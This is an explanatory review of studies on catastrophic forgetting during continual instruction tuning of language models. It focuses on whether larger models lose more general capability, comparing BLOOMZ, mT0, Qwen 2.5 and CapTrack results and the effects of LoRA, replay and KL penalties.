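# Evidence that larger language models forget more during continual instruction tuning

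## What is continual instruction tuning, and what counts as forgetting?

Continual instruction tuning means training a language model on one set of instruction-and-answer examples after another, without access to the earlier data. Developers do it to add skills to an existing model. Each round tends to improve the model on the new task but can lower its scores on tasks it could already do. Researchers call this drop "forgetting" or "catastrophic forgetting".

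In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found that larger language models tend to forget more, and called the trend surprising. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Earlier work on pretrained image classifiers had suggested that larger models forget less, and Riemer, Miehling and colleagues warn practitioners against taking comfort from it. The question matters in practice because anyone who adapts a large model would like its size to protect it from forgetting.

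### From pretraining to a sequence of tasks

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. A "7B model" has seven billion of them. Pretraining sets their values. The network receives text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The algorithm does this by minimising the loss, which is high when the model gives the real text a low probability. *Continual Learning of Large Language Models*, a survey by Shi, Xu and colleagues (2024), gives the loss as −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t.

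A language model that has learned to predict text from much of the web has picked up a lot of grammar and facts and some ability to reason, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning addresses this by training the model further on instructions paired with good answers. It is a form of fine-tuning, which means any further training of a pretrained model, usually on a much smaller dataset.

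Suppose a firm wants an instruction-tuned model to simplify text and, some months later, to write headlines. Luo and colleagues used both tasks. In the first round, the training data consist of requests to put a passage into simpler words, each with a target answer. One passage describes a man's father as an actor and singer and his mother as a homemaker and former beauty-pageant winner. The target calls the father an actor, leaves out his singing, and says the mother was once Miss New York, though the passage doesn't mention New York. Fine-tuning data often contain small errors like this. In the headline round, the model gets a news article about a computer-sales agreement, an instruction to write a title containing the word "computer", and a short headline as the target.

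Let M₀ be the starting model. Round m trains Mₘ₋₁, the model from the previous round, on the data for task m alone to produce Mₘ. The headline round, for instance, contains no simplification examples.

Even a single round of instruction tuning is a form of continual learning, because pretraining was an earlier task whose data are now missing. Riemer and colleagues think many practitioners have been doing continual learning without realising it, and that few test a model's general abilities afterwards.

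### Why new training damages old abilities

The model uses the same weights to write headlines and to answer chemistry questions, so changing them to improve one skill can impair the other.

Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on the current examples, g_new, which shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. It then changes the weights by −η g_new, where η is a small step size. If g_old is the gradient of the loss on the old data, the step changes that loss by roughly −η (g_new · g_old). The old loss falls if the product g_new · g_old is positive, meaning the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, and rises if it is negative. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't have the old data, so it never computes g_old and can't correct for a conflict between the gradients. Riemer and colleagues attribute forgetting to this mismatch between current and past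 data, arguing that the more consecutive steps training takes on the current task alone, the less likely those steps are to help with past tasks too.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of only two million parameters on four tasks in turn, all using three-digit numbers: addition, reversing digits, sorting digits, and addition modulo 1000. Under standard training, accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as the model learned the next. They then repeated the run, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model, sampled examples of the old tasks from that copy, and mixed these into the training data. With this change, the model no longer forgot the earlier tasks.

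This remedy is a form of replay, or mixing old or similar data into new training. Replaying the real pretraining data is seldom possible because, according to *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), those data are partly or fully proprietary for most modern models. Outsiders who fine-tune a released model must therefore use substitutes, such as public web text or the model's own output. Another option is a KL penalty, an extra loss term that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the original model.

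The KL penalty illustrates a trade-off found throughout this literature, between new-task gain and retention. New-task gain, or plasticity, is the improvement on the task being trained. Retention, or stability, is how much of its other performance the model keeps. When Riemer and colleagues set the penalty high, it nearly eliminated forgetting but also removed most of the new-task gain. A weaker penalty kept the gain but allowed some forgetting.

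Marek and colleagues dispute that learning new material must always conflict with retaining the old. They argue that a model can learn without forgetting if the loss contains some signal from earlier training and the network has spare capacity. They pretrained a model of six million parameters on 100 billion tokens, far more text than a network of that size can absorb, then trained it on Spanish with a penalty to protect its English. Because the model lacked spare capacity, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. The trade-off is therefore real for plain fine-tuning and for networks that are already full, but it isn't inevitable. Riemer and colleagues note that plain fine-tuning is probably also what most people do.

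### Two things a model can forget

After the headline round, the model may be worse at simplifying text, or at chemistry questions that it could answer before any fine-tuning. Shi and colleagues call the first loss horizontal forgetting, because it happens across a sequence of similar training rounds, and the second vertical forgetting, because it happens as the model goes from broad pretraining to narrow use.

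Researchers usually measure forgetting of earlier fine-tuned tasks by scoring each task right after its own training round and again after the last round, then averaging the differences. To measure forgetting of general capabilities, meaning abilities the model had before fine-tuning and was not retrained on, they compare the starting and fine-tuned models on broad benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding or instruction following.

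Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured both kinds of forgetting in the same models. After training on a sequence of mixed classification and text-generation tasks, Meta's Llama 3 8B chat model had lost 8.1 points on those tasks and 10.2 points on a set of four general tests. Llama 2 13B chat lost 3.8 points on the sequence but gained 4.7 on the general tests, mostly because its score on an object-counting test nearly doubled. A good result on one kind of forgetting is therefore weak evidence about the other.

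Most of the language-model studies with evidence on size and forgetting measure general capabilities. Luo and colleagues did so because earlier research had concentrated on previously trained tasks.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can reduce its general capabilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models to estimate the nutritional content of meals from English descriptions. The models became much better at this, but they also began to give a carbohydrate value for the input "Hello, world!". The 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 recognised non-food inputs 99.6% of the time before training and 10.7% of the time afterwards. Across 19 pairs of original and fine-tuned models, most of them popular downloads for mathematics and coding, general scores fell by an average of 33.2 points. That average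 depends heavily on tests of output format and language, where narrow training does the most visible harm, so it is not an estimate of how many facts the models lost.

How much forgetting a study finds depends on what it tests. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) define forgetting more broadly, as any systematic drift from the starting model that harms its capabilities, default behaviour or reliability in carrying out instructions. In their example, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data. Its score on a hard general-knowledge test rose by 0.4% and its instruction following by 0.7%, so those tests alone would suggest no forgetting, but its robustness across languages fell by 16.4%. They acknowledge that whether some drift is harmful depends on users' preferences. For example, users may prefer a model that gives shorter answers after legal training.

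Averages within a single benchmark can mislead too. If a model newly fails ten questions and newly passes ten others, its score doesn't change. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, argue that knowing one US president does not make up for forgetting another, so they count newly failed and newly passed questions separately. Most of the size comparisons use plain averages. Below, forgetting means a fall in score unless a study defines it otherwise.

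### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning, one of two common ways to carry out the training, changes all of a model's weights. This takes a lot of computing resources for a large model, and each specialised version is a complete new copy to store and run.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper alternative. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), describes freezing the pretrained weights and adding small trainable matrices to each layer. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant, a layer that used to compute θ₀x now computes

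y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

where θ₀ is the frozen weight matrix with k rows and d columns, θ_A has r rows and d columns, and θ_B has k rows and r columns. The rank r is small. Training usually starts with θ_B at zero, so that at first the model behaves exactly as before.

A 4,096-by-4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. With r = 32, the two LoRA matrices have about 262,000 entries between them, or 1.6% as many. This doesn't mean that LoRA can do only 1.6% of the damage, though Riemer and colleagues report that people often believe LoRA makes forgetting less of an issue. The product θ_B θ_A is still a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, and after training, developers can add it to θ₀ to get a single merged matrix in which any entry may have changed. The low rank means that the 16.8 million adjustments have to be combinations of 32 basic patterns, but it doesn't limit how many entries change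 or by how much. A broad habit such as "answer everything as if it were a meal" may well need only a few patterns.

So LoRA can overwrite old abilities, and only experiments can show whether it does so less than full fine-tuning. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which forgetting occurred with LoRA. Marek and colleagues compared the two methods on a model of 205 million parameters, which they pretrained on general text and then trained on mathematical text. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning and forgot more. This was one small model with one choice of settings, but it shows that training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee better retention.

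### Points lost, share lost and chance

Forgetting is hard to compare across model sizes because larger models usually start with higher scores. The absolute drop is the number of points lost on a benchmark, and the relative drop is that loss as a share of the starting score. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options per question.

Here is an invented example with two models that take the same four-option test before and after fine-tuning.

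| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score before | 40% | 60% |
| Score after | 30% | 45% |
| Absolute drop | 10 points | 15 points |
| Relative drop | 25% | 25% |
| Share of the above-chance score lost | 67% | 43% |

The larger model forgot more by absolute drop, and the two models forgot equally by relative drop. The last row counts only the part of the score above chance, which is 15 points for the smaller model and 35 for the larger. The larger model forgot less by that measure.

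Harmon and colleagues give a reason to care about the last row. If a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the four options, a score of 40% means it knew 20% of the answers and guessed a quarter of the remaining 80% correctly. A score of 60% means it knew about 47%. The smaller model therefore had fewer answers to forget, and its score will not normally fall much below 25% however badly the training goes. Real models don't guess uniformly, so the correction is approximate, but the floor matters in practice. Luo and colleagues observe that models of every size ended up close to random guessing on their four-option knowledge questions, although the largest had started highest.

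## Which experiments found that larger models forget more?

Larger models forgot more in two studies. Luo and colleagues fully fine-tuned models of roughly one to seven billion parameters on five tasks in a row. In 2025, Riemer and colleagues used the same five tasks but trained a different model family with LoRA, at sizes up to 14 billion parameters. Their study differs from the earlier one in too many ways to count as a replication, but it found a more regular increase in forgetting with model size.

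### Five writing tasks in a fixed order

Luo and colleagues wanted tasks unlike the ones their main models had already practised. They took five from a 2022 study by Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, each of which calls for a short piece of text:

1. Text simplification: put a passage into simpler words.
2. Empathetic dialogue: given an emotion such as "guilty", a description of a situation and a line of conversation, write a reply.
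3. Question generation: given a long answer, write the question it answers. One example is a passage about the kinetic-energy term in the Schrödinger equation.
4. Explanation: say why two sentences are unrelated, for example one about a singing church choir and one about cracks in the church's ceiling.
5. Headlines: write a title for an article under a constraint, such as including a given word.

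For simplicity, Luo and colleagues trained every model on the tasks in this one order, so their results don't show how much the order matters.

In each round, Luo and colleagues trained the model on one task's data for three passes, at a constant learning rate (the step size of each weight update) of 2 × 10⁻⁵. They trained most models on eight GPUs with four examples on each, so each update used 32 examples. To save resources, they trained models of about one billion parameters on four GPUs, again with four examples on each. Each update then used 16 examples, so these models received twice as many updates on the same data.

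Luo and colleagues then scored the models on four groups of tests. For domain knowledge they used MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, which they split into science and engineering, humanities, social science, and other subjects. For reasoning they used six tests: yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), physical common sense (PIQA), pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande), choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), mathematical word problems (MathQA), and choosing the next line of a dialogue (MuTual). For reading comprehension they used RACE, a set of school exam questions at two levels. The last group measured bias, or how strongly a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to a matching one that goes against the stereotype.

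All five training tasks require free-text answers, while the knowledge, reasoning and reading tests are multiple choice, so the training gave the models no practice with the test format.

### The FG formula

Luo and colleagues summarise the scores with a measure they call FG, which they calculate separately for each group of tests:

FG = (1/|E|) Σₑ (1/N) Σₘ [(R₀ᵉ − Rₘᵉ) / R₀ᵉ] × 100%

R₀ᵉ is the starting model's score on test e, and Rₘᵉ is its score on the same test after m rounds of training. The fraction in square brackets is the relative drop on test e after m rounds. FG is the average of this drop over the N rounds (five here) and the |E| tests in the group. Domain knowledge has four tests, so its FG is the mean of 20 relative drops.

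One of those 20 comes from the social-science questions, where the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOMZ model's score fell from 36.18% at the start to 26.06% after the last round, a relative drop of 28%.

FG gives every round equal weight, so earlier losses raise it more. A model that loses 20% of its score in the first round and then holds steady has an FG of 20. A model that loses 4% of its starting score in each of the five rounds also ends 20% down, but its FG is only 12. An FG close to the final relative drop therefore means that most of the loss came early.

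### Forgetting against size in BLOOMZ

BLOOMZ is a family of multilingual models made by instruction-tuning an earlier family, BLOOM. Its models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, which makes it convenient for studying the effect of size, though Luo and colleagues used only four models near the bottom of that range. For each group of tests, the table gives the average score before the first round and after the last, with FG on the line below.

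| | BLOOMZ 1.1B | BLOOMZ 1.7B | BLOOMZ 3B | BLOOMZ 7.1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge, score | 27.19 → 23.84 | 28.72 → 24.52 | 30.04 → 24.29 | 33.08 → 25.61 |
| Domain knowledge, FG | 9.54 | 10.72 | 14.63 | 18.37 |
| Reasoning, score | 47.37 → 41.97 | 48.30 → 44.96 | 56.17 → 47.03 | 59.15 → 49.24 |
| Reasoning, FG | 6.73 | 6.48 | 11.09 | 13.62 |
| Reading, score | 36.77 → 27.28 | 42.65 → 30.09 | 48.29 → 31.38 | 48.79 → 33.05 |
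| Reading, FG | 18.04 | 24.29 | 27.56 | 26.75 |

FG for domain knowledge rose with each increase in model size and nearly doubled from the smallest model to the largest. FG for reasoning doubled over the same range, despite a slight dip at 1.7B. FG was highest for reading comprehension at every size, though the 7.1B model forgot slightly less there than the 3B model. Luo and colleagues report one value per model, without error bars, so a difference as small as that between 6.73 and 6.48 means little.

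The 7.1B model still finished with the highest score in all three groups, but it lost most of its lead. On domain knowledge it began 5.9 points ahead of the 1.1B model and finished 1.8 points ahead.

Luo and colleagues base their explanation on this pattern. Larger models start with higher scores, and in their account all sizes finish at about the same level, so the larger ones lose more. This fits the domain-knowledge scores well, since all four models ended within two points of each other, but it fits the reasoning scores less well, because the 7.1B model finished 7.3 points above the 1.1B model.

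The two cases where FG did not rise with model size fit their explanation. On reading comprehension, the 3B and 7.1B models started within half a point of each other and forgot about equally. On reasoning, the 1.1B and 1.7B models started within one point of each other and also forgot about equally.

The bias scores fit as well, though loosely. They did not rise steadily with size at the start, and FG for bias didn't either, at 6.27, 7.78, 2.97 and 7.15 from the smallest model to the largest. (A positive FG is good news in this group. On sentences about physical appearance, for instance, the 7.1B model preferred the stereotype 75% of the time before training and about 64% afterwards.)

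FG is a relative measure, but it corrects for a higher starting score only if losses are proportional to that score. When all models fall to the same level, the one that started highest has lost the largest share of its score. For domain knowledge that level was close to the 25% that guessing would give, so a rising FG need not mean that the larger models lost more of what they knew.

The difference in batch size also complicates the comparison. Between models trained with the same batch size (1.1B against 1.7B, and 3B against 7.1B), FG rose with model size in four of the six cases and was about flat in the other two. FG for reasoning rose the most between 1.7B and 3B, from 6.48 to 11.09, but batch size changed along with model size at that step.

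It is hard to say which way this biases the result. If more updates cause more forgetting, as Riemer and colleagues argue in general, then the smallest models were at a disadvantage and the real size effect is larger than it appears in the table. A result for a small model at the larger batch size would have settled this, but Luo and colleagues didn't report one.

The scores on the new tasks don't support the explanation that larger models forget more because they learn new tasks more thoroughly. The 7.1B model lost more general capability than the 3B model but improved less on all five new tasks, though only slightly less on explanations. The two models finished within two points of each other on each task. On text simplification, for example, the 3B model went from 37.95 to 46.72 on a standard metric, and the 7.1B model went from 45.26 to 47.24.

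Luo and colleagues ran the same sequence on mT0, which had received similar instruction tuning to BLOOMZ but is an encoder-decoder model, in which one part reads the prompt and another writes the answer. BLOOMZ is decoder-only, so a single network does both.

Forgetting increased more with size in mT0 than in BLOOMZ. Between the 1.2B and 3.7B versions of mT0, the forgetting score (FG) rose from 9.18 to 20.15 for domain knowledge, from 7.75 to 16.73 for reasoning, and from 17.45 to 28.42 for reading. The two models forgot similar amounts at around one billion parameters, but mT0 forgot more at around three billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that BLOOMZ's word-by-word processing or a difference in training objectives might explain this, but they didn't test either idea.

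The reasoning scores fit poorly with their explanation of the size effect. The 3.7B mT0 model started 7.6 points below the 3B BLOOMZ model and so had less to lose, yet it forgot more, with an FG of 16.73 against 11.09. It also learned less, scoring 61.91 on the explanation task against 67.10 for BLOOMZ.

### Models of the same size that forget different amounts

Luo and colleagues also compared BLOOM with BLOOMZ and Meta's original LLaMA with Alpaca, all at about seven billion parameters. Alpaca is LLaMA after further training on 52,000 machine-generated instruction examples. In each pair, the only difference is that the second model had already gone through general instruction tuning.

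| Model | FG, domain knowledge | FG, reasoning | FG, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 7.1B | 13.54 | 6.67 | 12.00 |
| BLOOMZ 7.1B | 18.37 | 13.62 | 26.75 |
| LLaMA 7B | 34.57 | 31.33 | 31.72 |
| Alpaca 7B | 18.14 | 7.56 | 10.31 |

BLOOMZ's forgetting score (FG) was seven to nine points higher at 7.1 billion parameters than at 1.1 billion, depending on the group of tests. LLaMA's FG was 16 to 24 points higher than Alpaca's. On domain knowledge tests, the FG gap between BLOOM and BLOOMZ was smaller than the gap between the two sizes of BLOOMZ. The two gaps were about equal on reasoning, and the gap between BLOOM and BLOOMZ was much larger on reading comprehension. On reasoning, BLOOM at 7.1 billion parameters forgot no more than BLOOMZ at 1.1 billion.

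A model's training history can affect forgetting at least as much as its size does, so size comparisons are informative only within a family of models that share the same history. For example, a researcher who compared BLOOMZ at 3B with Alpaca at 7B would have concluded that the larger model forgets less on both reasoning and reading.

The two pairs also seem to show opposite effects of instruction tuning. BLOOMZ forgot more than BLOOM, while Alpaca forgot much less than LLaMA. Luo and colleagues again attribute the difference to the starting scores. Instruction tuning had raised BLOOMZ well above BLOOM, by 10.5 points on reading comprehension, and only 1.5 points of that lead remained after the five tasks. LLaMA and Alpaca started within about three points of each other, so Luo and colleagues consider them the fairer comparison and conclude that general instruction tuning can protect a model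 against later forgetting. That may be right, but only one pair of models supports it.

LLaMA's result also looks odd because the model seems to have done nearly all its forgetting in the first round or soon after. Its domain-knowledge score fell from 37.27 to 24.05, a relative drop of 35.5%, and its FG was 34.57. Those numbers are so close that the score must have been near its final level for most of the sequence. The same holds for reasoning and reading. LLaMA didn't learn much either, gaining 3.5 points on the explanation task while Alpaca gained 17.8. The settings, which Luo and colleagues used for every model, may not have suited this one.

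The 2025 journal version of the study extends the size comparison to a newer model family. In its abstract, Luo and colleagues report that forgetting also increased with size in Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, from 3 to 14 billion parameters. The abstract doesn't say by how much.

### A single round of training with LoRA

Riemer and colleagues used models from the same Qwen 2.5 family, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They chose LoRA because earlier studies of forgetting in language models had focused on full fine-tuning.

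They kept the five tasks but changed the data for one. The original headline data require a licence, so they used a freely available set of news articles and dropped the constraint on the headline. They used only 1,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples per task. With eight examples per update, one pass through a task's training data takes 125 updates.

The LoRA matrices had rank 32 and acted on what Riemer and colleagues call the key, value and output matrices. The LoRA matrices made up 0.22% to 0.46% of each model's parameters, with the lower percentages in the two larger models. The learning rate was 10⁻⁴. Riemer and colleagues picked these settings from preliminary runs on the 3B model and used them at every size. This matters because, according to *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), suitable settings let a 14B Qwen 2.5 model make similar gains on new tasks with little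 or no forgetting.

They measured forgetting as the absolute drop in a model's average score on six benchmarks. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU overlap with the tests Luo and colleagues used. The others are TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, HumanEval, which tests whether it can write working code, and IFEval, which tests whether it follows explicit instructions such as a word limit. They measured new-task gain with BERTScore, which rates how similar in meaning a generated text is to the reference answer. Every model had an average BERTScore of around 81 before training.

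The table shows results for plain LoRA fine-tuning, averaged over the five tasks with seven random seeds for each. The scores after training are the starting scores minus the drop.

| Qwen 2.5 size | Score before | Score after | Absolute drop | Relative drop | New-task gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.1 | 38.8 | 9.3 | 19.2% | 2.3 |
| 3B | 58.4 | 44.0 | 14.4 | 24.7% | 2.1 |
| 7B | 66.2 | 49.1 | 17.1 | 25.9% | 2.6 |
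| 14B | 68.3 | 47.4 | 20.9 | 30.6% | 2.9 |

Both the absolute and the relative drop rose with each increase in model size. The 14B model gained 0.6 points more on the new task than the 1.5B model but lost 11.6 points more.

Riemer and colleagues express these losses in terms of model size. After training on a thousand short examples, the 3B and 14B models scored below the untrained 1.5B model, and the 7B model scored about the same as it. The 14B model therefore lost the whole benefit of its size for general abilities. It also fell behind the 7B model, whereas the largest model in the experiment by Luo and colleagues stayed ahead of the smaller ones.

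They considered the explanation that larger models have more to lose, and replied that the relative drop also grows with size. This rules out the possibility that every model lost the same fraction of its score, which would have made only the absolute drops grow with size. It doesn't rule out scores falling towards a common floor, which would make the relative drops grow too.

The floor is hard to locate because the score averages six benchmarks with different chance levels. Random guessing gets a quarter of the MMLU questions right and essentially none of the coding problems. In any case, the four models did not converge on one level, and their final scores ranged from 38.8 to 49.1.

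Riemer and colleagues consider their size effect larger and more consistent than the one in Luo and colleagues' results. It is more consistent, and seven seeds per task make it more trustworthy, but whether it is larger depends on the measure. Between the smallest and the largest model, the absolute drop grew by 11.6 points in Riemer and colleagues' study and by about four points on domain knowledge in BLOOMZ. However, the relative drop in their study grew by a factor of about 1.6, while FG for domain knowledge in BLOOMZ grew by a factor of 1.9 over a somewhat narrower range of sizes.

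### How "continual" the LoRA experiment was

Each LoRA run seems to have started from the original model and covered only one task, with no model trained on all five in sequence. Riemer and colleagues don't say so outright, but they describe seven random seeds for each task, give a single starting score for each model, and compare each model before and after training.

Their experiment therefore covers only the first round of continual instruction tuning. It shows how much general capability models of each size can lose in a single update, but not whether the losses accumulate faster in larger models over many updates.

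If a model loses the same amount in each of five rounds, FG is 60% of the final relative drop. In the results from Luo and colleagues, FG for domain knowledge was between 73% and 81% of the final drop in the four BLOOMZ models. This comparison is approximate because FG averages the relative drops on separate tests, while the final drop here is calculated from the average score across those tests. The losses therefore probably came disproportionately in the early rounds, so a one-round experiment captures a large part of what a five-round experiment measures.

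The percentages are also similar across the four sizes, which suggests that the size gap opened early and didn't widen much afterwards. However, the models went through only five rounds, on short writing tasks, while a model that a company updates monthly for two years would go through 24.

### Replay and the KL penalty

Riemer and colleagues ran the same experiments with two remedies, and the results show how far the size trend depends on plain fine-tuning.

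One remedy is replay. As a stand-in for Qwen's pretraining data, they mixed in passages from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, and trained the model to predict the next token in those passages. A replay rate of 1 means one web passage for every fine-tuning example, so a rate of 3 takes four times as much computation as fine-tuning without replay.

They also tried replaying text that the model itself had generated, but it wasn't varied enough to make a meaningful difference. Marek and colleagues had more success with this on their tiny arithmetic model, where the old tasks were much easier to sample.

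The other remedy is a KL penalty, which changes the training loss to

L + β · KL(π_new ‖ π₀)

where L is the ordinary loss on the new task, π_new and π₀ are the output probabilities of the model in training and of the original, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

For a small change φ in the weights, the KL penalty is approximately ½ φᵀFφ, where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly each combination of weight changes alters the model's output. Training can therefore still make changes that barely affect the output, while changes that shift it a lot are heavily penalized. Riemer and colleagues interpret the penalty as a prior belief that the best model lies close to the original one. With LoRA, the penalty takes little compute because the original model remains available beneath the added matrices.

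The next table gives the absolute drop in general capabilities under a selection of these settings. A negative number means that the model improved.

| Training | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | New-task gain at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 9.3 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 20.9 | 2.9 |
| Replay rate 1 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 2.7 |
| Replay rate 3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 7.4 | 2.6 |
| Replay rate 7 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
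| KL penalty, β = 0.001 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 9.7 | 11.9 | 3.0 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 1.0 |
| Replay rate 3 and β = 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| Replay rate 3 and β = 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 2.1 |

Replay cut forgetting to about a third on average, and the models learned the new tasks about as well as before. Replay rates above 3 brought no further benefit on average. Larger models still forgot more, and the proportional gap widened because replay protected the small models better than the large ones. Under plain LoRA the 14B model lost 2.2 times as many points as the 1.5B model. At a replay rate of 1 it lost almost four times as many, and at a rate of 7 five times as many. The relative drop at a replay rate of 1 was 4.6% for the 1.5B model and 12.5% for the 14B model. Riemer and colleagues don't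 comment on this pattern.

With a KL coefficient of 0.01, the size trend nearly vanished. The largest drop was 2.0 points, at 14B, and the smallest was 0.1, at 3B, with no steady rise between them. This setting also reduced the average new-task gain from 2.5 to 1.8. The gain fell most in the 14B model, from 2.9 to 1.7.

The trend toward more forgetting in larger models disappeared only at settings where forgetting itself had almost disappeared, and a difference between sizes is hard to see when every number is close to zero. The penalty may have removed whatever made larger models more vulnerable, but these results can't confirm it. Wherever the models kept their full new-task gain, at a coefficient of 0.001 or with replay alone, the 14B model still forgot the most. This includes the combinations of replay with a coefficient of 0.001, which Riemer and colleagues recommend for keeping the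 full gain and which reduced average forgetting more than sevenfold at the higher replay rates.

Replay at a rate of 3 with a coefficient of 0.001 cut the 14B model's loss from 20.9 points to 3.8, and its new-task gain stayed at 2.9. Replay made far more difference than choosing a smaller model would have, so remedies matter more than model size to someone adapting a model.

Riemer and colleagues set aside higher starting scores as an explanation and offer no other reason why larger models should forget more. They suggest that larger models seem to forget less when the new dataset is large, as in continual pretraining. If so, larger models would forget more only when fine-tuned on small datasets. All of their own runs used 1,000 examples per task, so they couldn't test the effect of dataset size.

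The trend also does not appear in every experiment on this model family. *RL's Razor* (2025), the source of Riemer and colleagues' procedure for measuring forgetting, compares Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on science questions. The larger models started with better general capabilities, but the trade-off between learning the new task and keeping the old abilities was the same at all three sizes.

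## Which studies found no size effect, or the opposite, up to 80 billion parameters?

Most studies that compare forgetting across model sizes disagree with Luo and colleagues and with Riemer and colleagues. *RL's Razor* found no consistent trend, and neither did a study by Thede and colleagues of models with up to 80 billion parameters. Experiments on translation, on released models and on small networks trained from scratch found that larger models forget less. But few of these studies were designed to isolate the effect of size, and the comparison that includes the largest models is one of the hardest to interpret.

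### CapTrack: seven models from 4 to 80 billion parameters

CapTrack is the test suite that Thede and colleagues built to detect drift from a starting model. It combines 28 existing benchmarks, some of which they modified. The scores cover what a model can do when someone prompts it well, how it behaves by default (how long its answers are, for example, and what it refuses), and how reliably it carries out instructions such as keeping to a format or citing sources. They applied it to seven models that had already received instruction tuning from their developers:

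| Family | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 4B | 14B | 80B |
| Llama 3.1 and 3.3 (Meta) | none | 8B | 70B |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 4B | 12B | none |

Thede and colleagues further instruction-tuned each model on 60,000 examples, half from law or medicine and half general, to preserve broad abilities. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), both on its own and after instruction tuning. DPO trains a model to favour the better of two answers to the same prompt, with a frozen copy of the original model as a reference point.

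They deliberately did not adjust the settings for individual models. In instruction tuning, they trained every model for a single pass through the data with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of the rate Luo and colleagues used. They then expressed each score as a percentage change from the starting model's score.

Instruction tuning caused a much larger average loss than DPO (about 12.7% versus about 2.5%) when Thede and colleagues matched the data and settings of the two methods.

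Thede and colleagues averaged the legal-domain results over all the models in each size group. On most capabilities, the averages did not rise or fall steadily with model size. The clearest exception was citing sources, where smaller models lost more, mainly because they pointed to the wrong source. Thede and colleagues think citation may require more capacity than other skills.

Their results for individual capabilities lean slightly further towards smaller models losing more. Losses in mathematics, completeness of answers, keeping to an output format, and willingness to attempt an incomplete request fell mostly on the small and medium models. They saw no clear dependence on size for reasoning, coding, multilingual tests or instruction following. They describe no capability on which the large models lost most, although the results of Luo and colleagues and Riemer and colleagues would suggest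 that pattern.

### Why CapTrack's size groups are hard to compare

The three size groups contain different sets of model families. The small group has no Llama model and the large group has no Gemma model. Because the families differed greatly in how much they forgot, a difference between families can look like a difference between sizes.

Averages over mixed model families can't separate a size effect from differences between families. In their test of incomplete requests, Thede and colleagues cut the end off each prompt, including the question, and recorded how often the model still tried to respond instead of refusing. After instruction tuning on legal data, this rate fell by 17.5% in Llama models and by 54.9% in Gemma models, while Qwen models were unaffected. If size made no difference, and every Llama model lost 17.5%, every Gemma model 54.9% and every Qwen model nothing, the average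 loss would be 27% in the small group, 24% in the medium group and 9% in the large group. The damage would seem to fall mainly on small and medium models, which is the pattern that Thede and colleagues report for this test. A real size effect could produce the same pattern.

Comparing sizes within one family avoids this problem but leaves very little data. Only Qwen appears in all three groups, and its 80B model, unlike the other two, is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. All 80 billion parameters can store information, but only about 3 billion are active per token (the "A3B" in the model's full name), fewer than in the 4B model. It is therefore the largest Qwen model by total parameters and the smallest by active parameters, and which measure is relevant depends on why size should affect forgetting.

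Among ordinary dense models, the Llama pair has the widest size gap, from 8B to 70B, but the smaller model is Llama 3.1 and the larger is Llama 3.3. Thede and colleagues warn that undisclosed differences in the developers' earlier training could distort comparisons between families. Such differences could also distort comparisons between two releases within a family, since LLaMA and Alpaca behaved differently at the same size in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

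Measuring forgetting as a percentage change also favours the larger models. Thede and colleagues acknowledge that when two models lose the same number of points, the one with the higher starting score looks more stable. If larger models start higher and the percentage losses are equal, the larger models have lost more points. This can't fully explain the disagreement between CapTrack and Riemer and colleagues' study, because the relative drops in that study also grew with model size.

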